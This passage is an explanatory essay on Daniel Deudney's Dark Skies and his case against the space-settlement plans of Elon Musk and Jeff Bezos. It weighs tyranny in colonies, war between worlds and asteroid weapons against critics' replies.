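# Daniel Deudney's Critique of Elon Musk's and Jeff Bezos's Space Plans in Dark Skies

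## Deudney, Musk and Bezos: the book and the two plans

Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, the founders of the rocket companies SpaceX and Blue Origin, both say that settling space would protect humanity. Musk wants a city on Mars so that people survive if a disaster ends human life on Earth. Bezos wants millions and eventually a trillion people living in giant orbiting habitats, with heavy industry in space as well, so that Earth stays a good place to live. In *Dark Skies* (Oxford University Press, June 2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that space settlement in general would endanger humanity by making both extinction and tyranny more likely.

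Two terms come up throughout this dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Musk thinks a second home for humanity lowers this risk, while Deudney thinks it raises it. NewSpace refers to the privately led space companies that have grown up since about 2000, including Blue Origin, founded in 2000, and SpaceX, founded in 2002. The National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for space settlement, listed both in 2019 among the new commercial companies whose energy it hoped to use, along with smaller firms such as NanoRacks and Made in Space.

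### Deudney and his book

Deudney teaches international relations at Johns Hopkins University and previously worked in energy and environmental policy. According to his 2014 Cyber Dialogue biography, he was legislative director to Senator John Durkin and then a senior researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group in Washington. He wrote *Space, the High Frontier in Perspective* for Worldwatch in 1982, and the 2014 biography already lists *Dark Skies* among his current projects, so the book was not a quick reaction to the publicity around Musk and Bezos.

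His best-known earlier work is *Bounding Power* (2007), which shared the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award, according to Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney*. It is about how people can restrain violence between states without handing all power to one ruler. Realists in international relations hold that states with no common government above them must compete for security. Liberals hold that law, trade and democracy can limit this competition. Deudney treats both schools as fragments of an older republican tradition whose thinkers feared both anarchy, where nobody can restrain an attacker, and despotism, where nobody can restrain the government. His remedy is a system of mutual restraints modeled on the checks and balances in the US Constitution.

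Bleddyn Bowen, who reviewed *Dark Skies* for the site SpaceWatch.Global, reads it as a sequel to *Bounding Power*, in which Deudney argued that the threat of nuclear extinction calls for a change in how humans govern the world. In the new book, Deudney adds settling the solar system to the list of catastrophic threats. His questions about a Mars colony are therefore mostly about who could attack or rule whom once it exists, and less about whether the rockets will work.

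Deudney's name for the outlook he is examining is "space expansionism", the belief that expanding human activity into space is desirable and inevitable. In Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, a podcast interview, he described it as about a century's worth of thought and advocacy, and as one part of a much larger habit of forecasting technologies. On page 30 of the book he divides it into three strands and names each after its champions:

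- **Military expansionism** seeks military advantage from space. Deudney names it after Wernher von Braun, who built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States, and who urged the Americans to put nuclear-armed platforms in orbit.
- **Habitat expansionism** wants people to live permanently off Earth. Its namesake is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer who called Earth the cradle of humanity. Deudney includes here, as the reviewer for The New Atlantis lists them, orbiting habitats, planetary colonies, asteroid mining, the re-engineering of planets and the redesign of human beings to suit space.
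- **The Clarke-Sagan programme**, after the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan, uses space for the benefit of Earth. It covers arms control, scientific probes, satellites that watch over treaties and the environment, and joint work by the spacefaring states on deflecting asteroids.

Deudney largely favours the Clarke-Sagan programme and thinks that the other two create many existential risks. Byron Williston, in an essay for Boston Review, combines von Braun and Tsiolkovsky into a single "paradigm" that both settles space and arms it. It is better to keep them separate when judging Musk and Bezos, because both men have proposed habitat expansionism and neither plan includes ruling Earth from orbit. Combining them also assumes that settlers would bring weapons and war with them, which Deudney has to argue for.

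*Dark Skies* is organised around programmes rather than companies, and neither Musk nor Bezos is its subject. After two opening chapters and two on geography and technology, Deudney gives one chapter to each strand. Three more chapters set out his geopolitical theory and apply it, first to the space near Earth and then to the solar system. The conclusion is titled "Space for Earth". No chapter title mentions a firm or an entrepreneur. According to The New Atlantis, the introductory part includes Bezos's trillion people as one vision among several.

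Much of what circulates as Deudney's verdict on Musk and Bezos is therefore his verdict on space settlement, which reviewers have applied to the two men. The phrase "fantasy-engorged billionaires", for example, is Williston's, as is the wish to take their space toys away.

### Musk's city on Mars

Musk presented his plan at a congress in Guadalajara in September 2016, and the journal *New Space* published a summary, *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, the next year. In it, Musk says people will either stay on Earth until an extinction event wipes them out or become a "multi-planetary species". He does not predict an immediate doomsday, but he thinks one will come eventually.

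The city can insure humanity against the loss of Earth only if it is self-sustaining, because a settlement that still needed medicines or machine parts from Earth would die soon after Earth did. Musk puts the threshold for self-sufficiency at a million people. He chooses Mars mostly by elimination. Venus is too hot and acidic, Mercury is too close to the Sun, and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn are too far out. The Moon is small and airless, with fewer resources than Mars. Mars has a day of about twenty-four and a half hours and gravity 37 percent as strong as Earth's. It also has carbon dioxide in its air and ice in its soil, from which a chemical plant could make methane and oxygen to fuel the flight home.

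Moving a million people to Mars at 100 per ship would take 10,000 flights. Earth and Mars are well positioned for the trip only every 26 months, so Musk wants about 1,000 ships to leave together. He estimates that it would take 20 to 50 such departures, or 40 to 100 years from the first ship, to build a self-sustaining city.

Musk estimates that a seat to Mars would cost about $10 billion using the methods of the Apollo Moon landings. He wants to cut that 50,000-fold, to $200,000, roughly the price of a median American house. Reusing every part of the rocket would lower the cost by a factor of between 100 and 300. The rest of the reduction would have to come from refuelling in orbit, making propellant on Mars and choosing the right fuel.

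By January 2020 Musk had become more ambitious. *Elon Musk is still thinking big with SpaceX's Starship Mars-colonizing rocket* (Wall, 2020) collected his tweets about Starship, the vehicle meant to carry people to Mars. SpaceX would build 100 ships a year, reach 1,000 in ten years, and send perhaps 100,000 people each time Earth and Mars aligned. Someone asked whether this meant a million people on Mars by 2050, and Musk answered "Yes." That would be barely possible even if everything went right from the start, because a fleet completed in 2030 would send its tenth wave of 100,000 at about the end of 2049. SpaceX did not put its first astronauts into orbit until the end of May 2020, a few weeks before *Dark Skies* came out.

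### Bezos's colonies in open space

Bezos argues for going into space because he fears stasis, not extinction. In an on-stage interview with Alan Boyle of the news site GeekWire in May 2018, he said that staying on Earth would not necessarily end in extinction, because "we can defend this planet". In a speech a year later, printed in O'Reilly's *The Purpose of Going into Space*, he said that the "plan B" argument, that people need somewhere to go when Earth is destroyed, is unmotivating and that Earth is the best planet.

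Bezos's own argument is about energy. He told Boyle that a human body runs on about 100 watts, while a person in a rich country uses about 11,000 watts when hospitals, aircraft and everything else are counted. If total use keeps growing by a few percent a year, people would have to cover the whole surface of the Earth in solar cells within a few hundred years. The Space Review's *Blue Moon and the infrastructure of space settlement* (2019) reports that, at a Washington event that May, he described the choice as one between rationing on Earth and growth in a solar system whose resources are, for all practical purposes, unlimited.

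The arithmetic of compounding is right. Anything that grows by 3 percent a year is a thousand times larger after 234 years. The premise is easier to attack. Ben Little and Alison Winch, two media scholars writing for PERC, call the argument Malthusian and complain that it neglects technological change. Bezos has a partial answer, which is that people have used energy more efficiently with every decade and still used more of it. But growth would compound in space too. At 3 percent a year, today's energy use would overtake the Sun's entire output in roughly a thousand years. Settling space would therefore postpone the end of growth for a long time by human standards, but not prevent it.

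Bezos wants people to live in O'Neill colonies, large rotating habitats that the Princeton physicist Gerard K. O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. Bezos read O'Neill's book *The High Frontier* several times in high school and went to some of his seminars at Princeton. The best-known design is a pair of closed cylinders, each about 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across, with air inside and the ground on the inner wall.

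The cylinder rotates to simulate gravity. As it turns, the wall pushes the people standing on it towards the axis, and they feel that push as weight. The acceleration is *a = ω²r*, where *r* is the radius and *ω* is the rate of turning in radians per second. A cylinder with a radius of 3.2 kilometres gives full Earth weight if it turns once in just under two minutes. For the same weight, a wheel with a radius of only 100 metres would have to turn three times a minute, which is enough to make some people sick. The two cylinders turn in opposite directions so that their gyroscopic effects cancel and the pair can keep pointing at the Sun.

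Large mirrors outside the hull would reflect sunlight through long windows, and tilting the mirrors would create day and night. The building material would come from the Moon, because lifting millions of tons out of Earth's gravity would cost far too much. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of Earth's and there is no air to slow a launch, so an electromagnetic track called a mass driver could fling ore to the building site. Asteroids would supply more material later. O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, believed that people could build self-sufficient habitats of this kind within two decades, but nobody has built one.

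Bezos prefers built habitats to planets mainly because they offer more room. The Moon and Mars together would at best double the surface that people have on Earth, whereas builders can keep adding habitats until the material runs out. He thinks the solar system could hold a trillion people, and likes to say that they would include a thousand Mozarts. In Business Insider's *Watch Jeff Bezos reveal Blue Origin's detailed plan for colonizing space* (2019), he says one colony could hold a million people or more; at a million each, a trillion people would need a million colonies.

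His other reason, he told Boyle, is that most settlers will want to visit Earth. A colony near Earth would let them come and go, while a planet with few launch dates and a costly landing is somewhere "you go and stay".

Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019) quotes Bezos on an Earth "zoned residential and light industry", with polluting industries moved to space, where he says factories would have solar power around the clock. He expects this to start making sense in some decades, perhaps a hundred years, and he does not expect to build the colonies himself. He sees his generation's job as building the "road to space", which includes reusable rockets and a lander to reach the ice on the Moon.

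According to the publisher's description of *Dark Skies*, both Bezos and Musk "are planning to colonize Mars". This is wrong about Bezos. A year earlier, The Economist's *Back to the future* (2019) had reported that he had no interest in Mars or any planet other than Earth. Williston makes much the same mistake when he lists Bezos among the believers in Mars colonization.

The mistake matters because Deudney's attack on the idea of a colony as insurance against extinction answers Musk directly, but Bezos has already rejected that idea. To answer Bezos, Deudney needs his other claim, that large settlements are inherently dangerous wherever people put them.

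### What Deudney would stop, and what he would keep

Deudney calls his position "Cautious Soterianism", after Soteria, the Greek goddess of safety. He places it between an uncritical love of technology and a Luddite fear of it. It means regulating most space activities and relinquishing a few, and by relinquishment he means "completely forgoing a technology or activity". His list of things to relinquish includes the colonization of Mars and the asteroids. It also includes large structures in space, which would rule out O'Neill colonies.

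Accounts of the book leave it unclear how long Deudney wants humanity to put off expanding into space. In the publisher's description, he urges humanity to "fully relinquish the quest". Al Globus, an advocate of orbital settlements who answered the book in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, reads him as saying never, or at least not for several centuries. The text supports a long delay better than a permanent halt. Deudney concedes on page 364 that humanity must leave the Earth to survive in the very long term, and concludes on page 381 that it should attempt no ambitious expansion for at least the next several centuries. In the meantime, he would keep useful satellites and a modest, mostly robotic science programme. He told Literary Hub that probes keep getting cheaper, while keeping a human being alive in space costs about what it did fifty years ago.

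## Historical evidence: inherited ideas, frontiers and ships

Deudney claims that Musk and Bezos are repeating an old creed, and parts of this history are easy to check. Tsiolkovsky wrote in a 1911 letter that Earth is the cradle of humanity but that nobody can live in a cradle forever. Space advocates still quote the line, as Williston notes in Boston Review. Tsiolkovsky's novel *Beyond the Planet Earth* (1920) describes people living in orbit and growing food in greenhouses there, half a century before O'Neill published his designs.

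### The line of descent

Bezos acknowledges his debt to O'Neill's *The High Frontier* (1976). According to The Space Review's 2025 review of *More Everything Forever*, a book by the science writer Adam Becker, Becker discusses O'Neill's settlements largely because of the impression they made on Bezos as a teenager in Florida in the early 1980s.

It is harder to establish whose ideas influenced Musk. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin published *The Case for Mars* in 1996, and SpaceX gave the same title to a promotional video that Musk narrates. Since 1990 Zubrin had also urged that crews make fuel for the return flight from Martian air, which is part of Musk's plan too. These parallels show that the two men share ideas, but not that Musk took his reasons from Zubrin. In *Astrotopia*, a hostile review of a book by the religion scholar Mary-Jane Rubenstein, Skran (2023) complains that she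 reduces the whole space movement to Bezos with his muses and Musk with his "supposed guru" Zubrin.

According to Mattera's *La menace de l'espace*, a 2022 review for the French site La Vie des Idées, Deudney attributes the present space boom mainly to the renewed rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, and secondly to private money. In this account, Musk, Bezos and Richard Branson, the founder of Virgin Galactic, sell dreams of expansion to the public in the language of American libertarianism, though no one knows whether the dreams are workable or good.

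The description fits Musk better than Bezos. SpaceX's terms of service for Starlink, its satellite internet network, require customers to recognise Mars as a "free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. *Musk and Bezos Offer Humanity a Grim Future in Space Colonies*, an opinion article in Scientific American, says this is untrue because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes some nation responsible for any activity on other worlds. Bezos bases his argument on energy use, and someone who wanted higher taxes and a larger NASA could accept every step of it.

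Deudney calls libertarianism "the political philosophy of the politically naive (or the cynical rich)" and says it is good at privatising the benefits of public spending. The blogger Peter McCluskey lists this among the book's insults in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023). But the remark about public spending has some basis, since The New Republic reported in 2020 that NASA would pay SpaceX $2.6 billion for six trips to the space station and back.

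Libertarian support for space expansion is also relatively recent. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, writes that from the later nineteenth century until the 1960s, people who wanted to change society tended to favour going into space. Some of the Russian thinkers known as cosmists tied spaceflight to social reform. After the failed revolution of 1905, Alexander Bogdanov, arguably second only to Lenin among the Bolsheviks, wrote popular fiction about a communist Mars. By the 1960s attitudes had changed. Malcolm X attacked the American space programme in 1963, and civil rights protesters gathered at the gates of the launch site on the eve of Apollo 11. Since both communists and billionaires have wanted to settle Mars, the case against settlement cannot rest on the politics of its current advocates.

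Major Matthew Sanchez, who reviewed *Dark Skies* for the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, complains that the opening chapter groups Musk and Bezos with Carl Sagan and Immanuel Kant. He adds that Deudney never properly defines a space expansionist, and wonders whether his father, who photographs the Moon through a telescope, would count. His father would not, because someone can photograph the Moon without wanting people to expand into space.

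The complaint that Deudney lumps different thinkers together has more merit. Sagan's advice on other worlds was "Visit yes, settle not yet", which is close to Deudney's own view. In *Brightening the Skies*, a reply to Deudney, Crawford (2022), a planetary scientist who favours settlement, doubts that such different men fit the three named strands. Von Braun is evidence for this doubt, because Deudney names military expansionism after him, but he was also among the first to popularise orbiting habitats and Mars colonies.

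Tracing the history of these ideas can show that people who agree did not reach their views independently. If Bezos learned about orbiting colonies from O'Neill, his support is not independent evidence that they would work. The history can also explain why good and bad arguments spread together. But even a clear line of influence would not show that any of the arguments is false, and Deudney's preferred programme also draws on earlier thinkers, Clarke and Sagan.

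Reason's *The Case for Space Billionaires*, a defence that does not address Deudney, concedes that the grand talk may be a rationalisation by little boys who want to ride on rockets. It replies that markets sometimes make one person's frivolous dream come true for millions who share it. Whether this dream is worth wanting still depends on the arguments for it.

### Evolution and better successors

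In the SpaceX video, Musk presents the history of life as a series of steps, from single cells to complex bodies, from sea to land, and on to consciousness. He treats making life "multiplanetary" as the next step and says that anything important enough to fit on the scale of evolution is important. The argument still needs a reason to think this step would be good, because mass extinctions are important on that scale too, and nobody should try to cause one.

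Deudney accepts the comparison with evolution and extends it, as Williston explains in Boston Review. Populations that spread out and lose touch can become separate species, as they did on the Galápagos Islands. People on scattered worlds would adapt to different conditions, and technology could speed this up. Species that spread and diversify also compete, so the history of life gives no reason to expect these diverging human groups to get along.

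Deudney thinks expansionists overlook this because they assume that whoever comes after humans will be a great improvement on them. He calls this the "ascensionist assumption", the idea that moving up into space also improves people's morals and politics. Evolution cannot support it, since natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is tolerant. But it is not clear that Musk or Bezos needs the assumption. Musk's insurance argument requires only that some humans survive, and Bezos wants more people of the present kind, including more Mozarts.

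Deudney's prediction depends on isolation. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how far populations drift apart by chance when they exchange migrants. The share of genetic variation that lies between them settles near *F = 1/(4Nm + 1)*, where *N* is the number of breeding individuals in each population and *m* is the fraction who arrive from outside in each generation, so *Nm* is the number of migrants per generation. *F* is 0.2 with one migrant per generation and about 0.00025 with a thousand.

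Musk's fleets would carry far more people than that, and Bezos's colonists would come and go. Chance alone would not split either group from the rest of humanity while the ships kept running. However, the formula leaves out natural selection and deliberate redesign, and redesign would produce Deudney's new species faster. The formula also stops applying when the traffic stops, and Musk wants a self-sustaining city for exactly that situation.

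Globus replies in The Space Review that new species take a long time to form, and that genetic or cybernetic modification could happen even if everyone stayed on Earth, though he concedes it would be harder to hide there. Cody_Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, raises an objection about values, which facts about evolution can't settle. Cody_Fenwick argues that Deudney treats descendants who differ greatly from us as if humanity had died out, and hardly considers that their lives might be well worth living.

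### The frontier

Space advocates also inherited the word "frontier". In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner credited American democracy and inventiveness to the open land in the West. O'Neill used the word in the title of his book *The High Frontier*, and in 1994 Zubrin published an essay applying Turner's thesis to Mars. According to Deudney, the frontier idea rests on a belief that civilisations that explore and innovate do better than those that turn inward.

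The comparison with the Americas fails first because European settlers found breathable air, running water, fertile soil and people who already knew how to live there. Becker goes further and doubts that a large city on Mars is possible at all. Because of problems such as radiation and toxic soil, he writes, "Mars would make Antarctica look like Tahiti". His reviewer in The Space Review accepts the difficulties but says that Becker confuses what is impossible now with what will always be impossible, since an engineer in 1925 could not have built an F-35 fighter.

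Deudney also stresses how hostile space is, but his main argument depends on settlements succeeding. If Becker is right, there will never be a self-sufficient Mars settlement that could threaten Earth, and much of Deudney's warning is unnecessary.

According to Current Affairs' *Manifest Destiny in Space* (2023), Rubenstein's *Astrotopia* (2022) compares the colonies that Musk and Bezos promise with religious myths of a promised land, and warns that such myths can excuse injustice now for the sake of a glorious destiny. Skran reports that Rubenstein also uses pantheism to argue that rocks should have rights. According to the engineer Kenneth Roy, who reviewed Deudney for the site Centauri Dreams, Deudney also regards expansionism as a kind of religion based on science. But Deudney's argument doesn't depend on rocks having rights, because he is worried about what settlers might do to other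 people.

This is why Deudney passes over the most familiar complaint about colonies, that they dispossess the people already living there. European colonisation was an atrocity for that reason, but Mars has no inhabitants. As Cody_Fenwick explains, Deudney instead draws on the rivalry among the colonisers, who could also fight over empty land.

In Bayesian Investor, McCluskey tests the analogy against Britain's history. He counts about 11 years of war between Britain and its colonies or former colonies in the four centuries since 1600, and thinks this ought to reassure Deudney. But the count leaves out wars between rival colonial powers, which matter most here. In the Seven Years' War, for example, Britain and France fought over North America.

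McCluskey is more worried by a much older migration. The people who left Africa diverged from those who stayed, and their descendants became powerful enough to dominate central Africa. Skran cites the same migration as a hopeful precedent, in which small groups set out and eventually reached Australia, the Americas and Europe. The analogy can't settle the disagreement because both sides can easily use it.

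The reviewer for The New Atlantis imagines a European intellectual of about 1700 who correctly foresees the destruction of indigenous peoples, the wars over colonies and the fall of the old regimes, and so urges governments to allow only the most limited contact with the Americas. The reviewer doubts that Deudney can help anyone decide whether the world would have been better off if governments had followed this advice. The question is much easier to answer for the indigenous peoples, but there is no counterpart to them on Mars.

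Deudney can look inconsistent here, since he rejects the frontier analogy as a reason to expect progress but accepts it as a reason to expect violence. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* says he assumes that people will be much the same in space as on Earth, even though their surroundings will differ. That assumption is reasonable and removes the inconsistency. It implies that settlers would still be capable of war, but whether they would have cause for one depends partly on their surroundings.

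### Ships, air and freedom

Deudney expects "the perfection of despotism" in space settlements, which many space advocates expect to be freer than Earth. His main evidence is how ships are governed. "Ships are never governed as democracies," he writes, because running the machine requires restricting everyone's rights.

The argument starts from settlers' constant dependence on machinery for air, water, light and food, which a small number of people will control. Bowen stresses that the others cannot leave, because there is nothing outside to live on. Whoever runs the air supply can therefore punish people without an army. Roy adds that because a settlement is fragile, its rulers would want to find and remove unstable people before they do damage. Fear of attack from other settlements would give the rulers another excuse.

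That last step is weaker than the others, because outside danger may help a tyrant but does not produce one by itself. Globus points out in The Space Review that the classic totalitarian states faced no significantly greater threat than countries such as Britain and Switzerland, and that North and South Korea developed opposite political systems in similar circumstances.

Deudney's "never" is also too strong. In Bayesian Investor, McCluskey offers eighteenth-century pirate ships as a counterexample. Pirate crews elected their captains and could depose them, although a captain had full command in a fight. Crews also owned their ships jointly, whereas a merchant captain answered to owners on shore. A dangerous machine may well need one person in charge during an emergency, but how that person behaves the rest of the time seems to depend a good deal on who owns the machine.

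A single company might own a settlement on Mars. The opinion article in Scientific American describes a hypothetical town of a million where the company owns the buildings, the water and the air, and where settlers who borrowed money for the passage are in effect indentured servants. Even at the fare Musk hopes for, many people would have to borrow. Chances to leave would be more than two years apart, and the company might own the ships too. A government on Earth could try to help the settlers by stopping the supply flights, but this might kill them.

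The article does not cite Deudney, and it relies heavily on Musk's record as an employer, which is poor evidence about who will be running a city decades from now. The argument from ownership does not need that record, because a kind owner would hold the same power over the air and could sell it or leave it to somebody worse. Musk said in 2016 that he expected direct democracy on Mars, but voting would give residents little power if they could lose their air for how they voted.

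Bowen asks whether billionaires would run their colonies the way they run their factory floors. He finds Deudney too pessimistic about extinction but calls the potential for tyranny in space "all too plausible", and he also applies the point about air and water to O'Neill colonies. Such a colony would be worse than a town on Mars in one respect, because everyone would live inside one hull and whoever controlled the mirrors would control the daylight. Leaving ought to be easier so close to Earth, and a second colony might take in people who fled the first, but neither would help if the rulers also controlled the shuttles.

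Zubrin relies on this kind of choice. In a 2021 talk that Crawford describes, he argued that people will not freely emigrate to totalitarian colonies, citing the millions who chose the United States and the very few who chose totalitarian countries. Reason likewise welcomes competition between billionaires with different goals, arguing that it has served buyers of cars and phones well. Competition restrains a colony that is still recruiting, but it does much less to protect people who have already arrived, and their children will not have chosen to live there. In the discussion after Zubrin's talk, Charles Cockell, who has written about tyranny in space since 2009, pointed out that totalitarian governments on Earth might found colonies of their own.

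Crawford takes the danger seriously enough to want a constitution in place before there are any colonies. He notes that most immigrants to the United States joined a country that already had a working federal government. He would make every colony part of a larger federation from the start, with guaranteed rights that local administrators would find hard to overturn. The United States added 37 states to the original 13, and none has become totalitarian. He also doesn't think the solar system is too big for a federation, since a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars, while one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

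Deudney dismisses the idea of a solar federation, comparing it with the failed attempts to federate the British Empire in the late nineteenth century. McCluskey finds this example strange because Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have got on well without a federation. But their good relations are little evidence of whether a federation could protect people from their own local rulers, as Crawford needs it to.

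The American record is less comforting on that point than Crawford suggests. The federation admitted slave states for decades, and ending slavery there took a civil war, which he acknowledges as the great exception. A court order could reach Mars in 20 minutes, but the marshals sent to enforce it would take months to arrive and would then rely on air supplied by the people they had come to arrest.

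## Geopolitical theory: would colonies make extinction more likely?

A ruler who controls the air in a Mars settlement endangers the people who breathe it, but Deudney's larger claim is that colonies would endanger everyone else too. As Milligan quotes him, he expects expansion across the solar system to bring "highly violent war, extreme levels of oppression, and the eventual extinction of humanity". He derives this prediction from a theory about how geography and technology shape politics, though comparisons with frontiers and ships make it easier to picture.

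### From geography to war

Deudney's theory starts from how far apart people live and how much they can harm one another. According to The New Atlantis, he thinks such material facts determine some human choices and leave others open. Groups that can barely reach each other can manage without a common government. Once they can destroy each other within an hour, he thinks they need strong mutual restraints, which is why he wants arms control on Earth.

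Deudney argues that settling space would make restraint both more necessary and harder to achieve. People who move large ships and asteroids around the solar system could use the same enormous energies against each other. Distance, drifting cultures and eventually genetic change would hinder political unity, as McCluskey summarises the argument. Deudney also expects an "extremely offense dominant" system (quoted in Law & Liberty), in which attacking is easier than defending. Even a government that wants peace would then have a reason to strike first, because it might not survive an attack.

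Cody_Fenwick reports that Deudney considers Earth an easy target that is hard to defend, partly because of its gravity. To leave a planet for good without further thrust, an object must reach the planet's escape speed, which is 11.2 kilometres per second for Earth and 5.0 for Mars. The energy needed grows with the square of the speed, so a kilogram leaving Earth needs about five times as much as a kilogram leaving Mars. An O'Neill colony has almost no gravity to overcome. Earth's stronger gravity also makes falling objects hit harder. If the air did not slow it, a kilogram falling to Earth from far away would hit with at least 15 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, compared with about three times on Mars.

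Although Earth holds the low ground, it has some advantages over an O'Neill colony. Its atmosphere burns up small objects that would pierce a colony's hull, and its eight billion people don't all depend on a single hull to survive.

Globus, in The Space Review, objects that geopolitical theory was developed for the surface of a sphere. France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 to 401 million kilometres, and Deudney does not explain how the theory should change to account for this. The objection is fair and makes his predictions less certain, but it gives no reason to expect a better outcome.

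Deudney compares a colony on Mars to the first cancer cell in a body, which is dangerous because of what it will become. George Perkovich, who quotes the comparison in *An Inflection Point for Space* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), thinks Deudney does not adequately explain why a colony and its home world would come into conflict. The comparison does not explain this either. Unlike a tumour, a Mars colony would stop growing, and probably die, unless people kept paying for ships.

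### The six threats

Table 10.3 of *Dark Skies* lists six threats from space settlement. The severity ratings below are given as Globus reports them. Deudney's list is about settlement in general, so the last column is inferred from Musk's and Bezos's plans.

| Threat | Deudney's term | Severity | Mars city or O'Neill colonies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between worlds | Malefic geopolitics | Catastrophic | Both, but Mars would be more isolated |
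| Asteroids used as weapons | Natural threat amplification | Catastrophic | Both, and colony builders would want asteroids for material |
| Collapse of arms restraint | Restraint reversal | Serious | Both, but O'Neill colonies would be closer to Earth |
| Oppressive world government on Earth | Hierarchy enablement | Serious | Both, for the same reason |
| Descendants who are no longer human | Alien generation | Existential | Mainly Mars, if colonists near Earth keep coming and going |
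| Unknown dangers | Monster multiplication | Existential | Both, but a million colonies would try more things than one city |

Most of these threats make the others worse. Settlers who grow apart from Earth have less reason to trust it, and fear of war gives both sides a reason to prepare weapons, including asteroids. States on Earth facing an armed colony would find it harder to give up nuclear weapons or forgo other dangerous technologies. And with more separate groups inventing things, somebody is more likely to invent something that causes a disaster nobody foresaw.

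The link to world government is less obvious. A government of the whole Earth would have no foreign enemies, so Deudney writes that it would "not need to mobilize, concentrate, or employ violence capacity against outside threats" (p. 308). Armed colonies would give it enemies and a reason to demand obedience. Roy draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that nobody inside a worldwide version of North Korea could overthrow it, so colonies might be the only outside force able to restrain it. North Korea is an awkward example for him, because decades of outside pressure have not weakened its rulers' control.

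Deudney argues that new species would also remove a safeguard. When all the enemies in a war are human, anyone who releases a germ that kills every human risks dying of it, but enemies with different biology would not run that risk. McCluskey replies that smallpox devastated the Americas even though the people who brought it and the people it killed were the same species, and that the danger depends more on how fast people develop defences.

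Only the last two threats in the table count as existential in themselves. A war between worlds might have a winner, and Cody_Fenwick asks why it would kill everyone on both sides. If Mars destroyed Earth and survived, humanity would not be extinct, although the colony Musk wanted as insurance would have caused the disaster. Deudney can still call it extinction if the winners are no longer human, but his argument then depends heavily on his disputed view of such descendants.

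Bowen reports that Deudney calls one strand of space expansionism, though not Musk or Bezos by name, an "expensive suicide cult". Deudney means that people who promise to save humanity are spending a great deal on something that would kill it. Bowen finds the charge less absurd than it sounds, since settlers might acquire weapons that could cause a mass extinction. But he thinks people can already destroy themselves and that living in space would not change this. "Suicide" is a poor word for a plan whose supporters want to survive, and using it assumes that settlement would be fatal.

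### Aiming an asteroid

The asteroid threat is the easiest to test with numbers. A rock 300 metres across, with a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, has a mass of about 35 million tonnes. At 20 kilometres per second, its kinetic energy (*½mv²*) is about 7 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 1,700 megatons of TNT, compared with 50 megatons for the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

An asteroid's impact energy grows with the cube of its diameter. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a 2024 analysis for the philanthropic group Founders Pledge, puts the combined yield of all nuclear weapons since 1945 at 13,000 megatons. (SSSB stands for "small solar system body".) A rock about 600 metres across would match that yield. The publisher's description of Deudney's book mentions bombs "millions of times" more destructive than all nuclear weapons. Even one million times 13,000 megatons would take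 a rock about 60 kilometres across, several times as wide as the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Suppose the 300-metre rock is heading for the centre of the Earth and will arrive in ten years, or about 315 million seconds. A single push that gives it a sideways speed of 2 centimetres per second would shift it by about 6,300 kilometres in that time. That is roughly the Earth's radius, so the rock would just miss, if one ignores orbital effects. Earth's gravity would pull in some near misses, so a careful defender would push a little harder.

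Asteroid deflection is the classic case of dual use, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. Deudney calls the technologies for the two tasks "essentially identical" in *Planet wars*, a piece for Open Forum that he wrote before NASA's DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022.

Steering an asteroid into Earth is much harder than steering one away, even if the engines are identical. A defender can push twice as hard as necessary and still succeed. An attacker has to start with an asteroid that would miss. If it would pass a million kilometres from Earth in ten years' time, the attacker must change its speed by about 3.2 metres per second, 160 times as much as the defender needs, and an error of about 0.6 percent in that push makes it miss. Hitting a chosen country would take far more precision, and anyone who noticed during those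 ten years could push the asteroid away again.

Globus adds that astronomers have good reason to track every large asteroid near Earth anyway, so an attacker would need a spy to hide the new orbit. Several independent tracking networks would make even that very difficult. Nuclear bombs are smaller, faster to use and easier to hide than asteroids. The Founders Pledge analysis cites a RAND study that found attackers could use small asteroids in place of nuclear weapons, but would have to wait months for the impact, and the conflict might be over by then.

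Deudney's best reply is that colonies change who might want such a weapon. He considers bombardment more plausible after colonisation than among states on Earth, whose leaders would have to live with the results. The Founders Pledge analysis argues that Earth will probably still contain rival countries, so a Martian government might want to defeat one of them without ruining the planet. That government would probably also have better weapons, such as energy beams.

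Globus argues that if asteroids make poor weapons, Deudney's fears about war, treaties and world government lose their support. His answer makes asteroids less frightening but does little about the threat of war, because settlers could bring or build the nuclear bombs he considers superior.

Deudney favours a joint asteroid defence belonging to a consortium of leading states. The consortium would draw its staff from their armed forces and have sole legal authority to move asteroids. He writes that letting private companies develop the technology would be like letting them develop the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The New Atlantis warns that a military body with this monopoly could abuse it in a crisis, and sees the slow decision-making of international organisations as the consortium's main advantage over a world government. Deudney concedes that if the consortium broke up, several states would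 be left with the weapon.

### A future with colonies and a future without

Globus's main complaint is that Deudney describes the dangers of a future with colonies but never compares it with a future without them. Globus lists five threats that exist with or without colonies: a large asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, a pandemic and runaway technology. He argues that any of these could kill everyone while all humans live on Earth. Once colonies can survive without Earth, he argues, colonists would survive most of these disasters and could repopulate Earth and restock it with the species they had kept.

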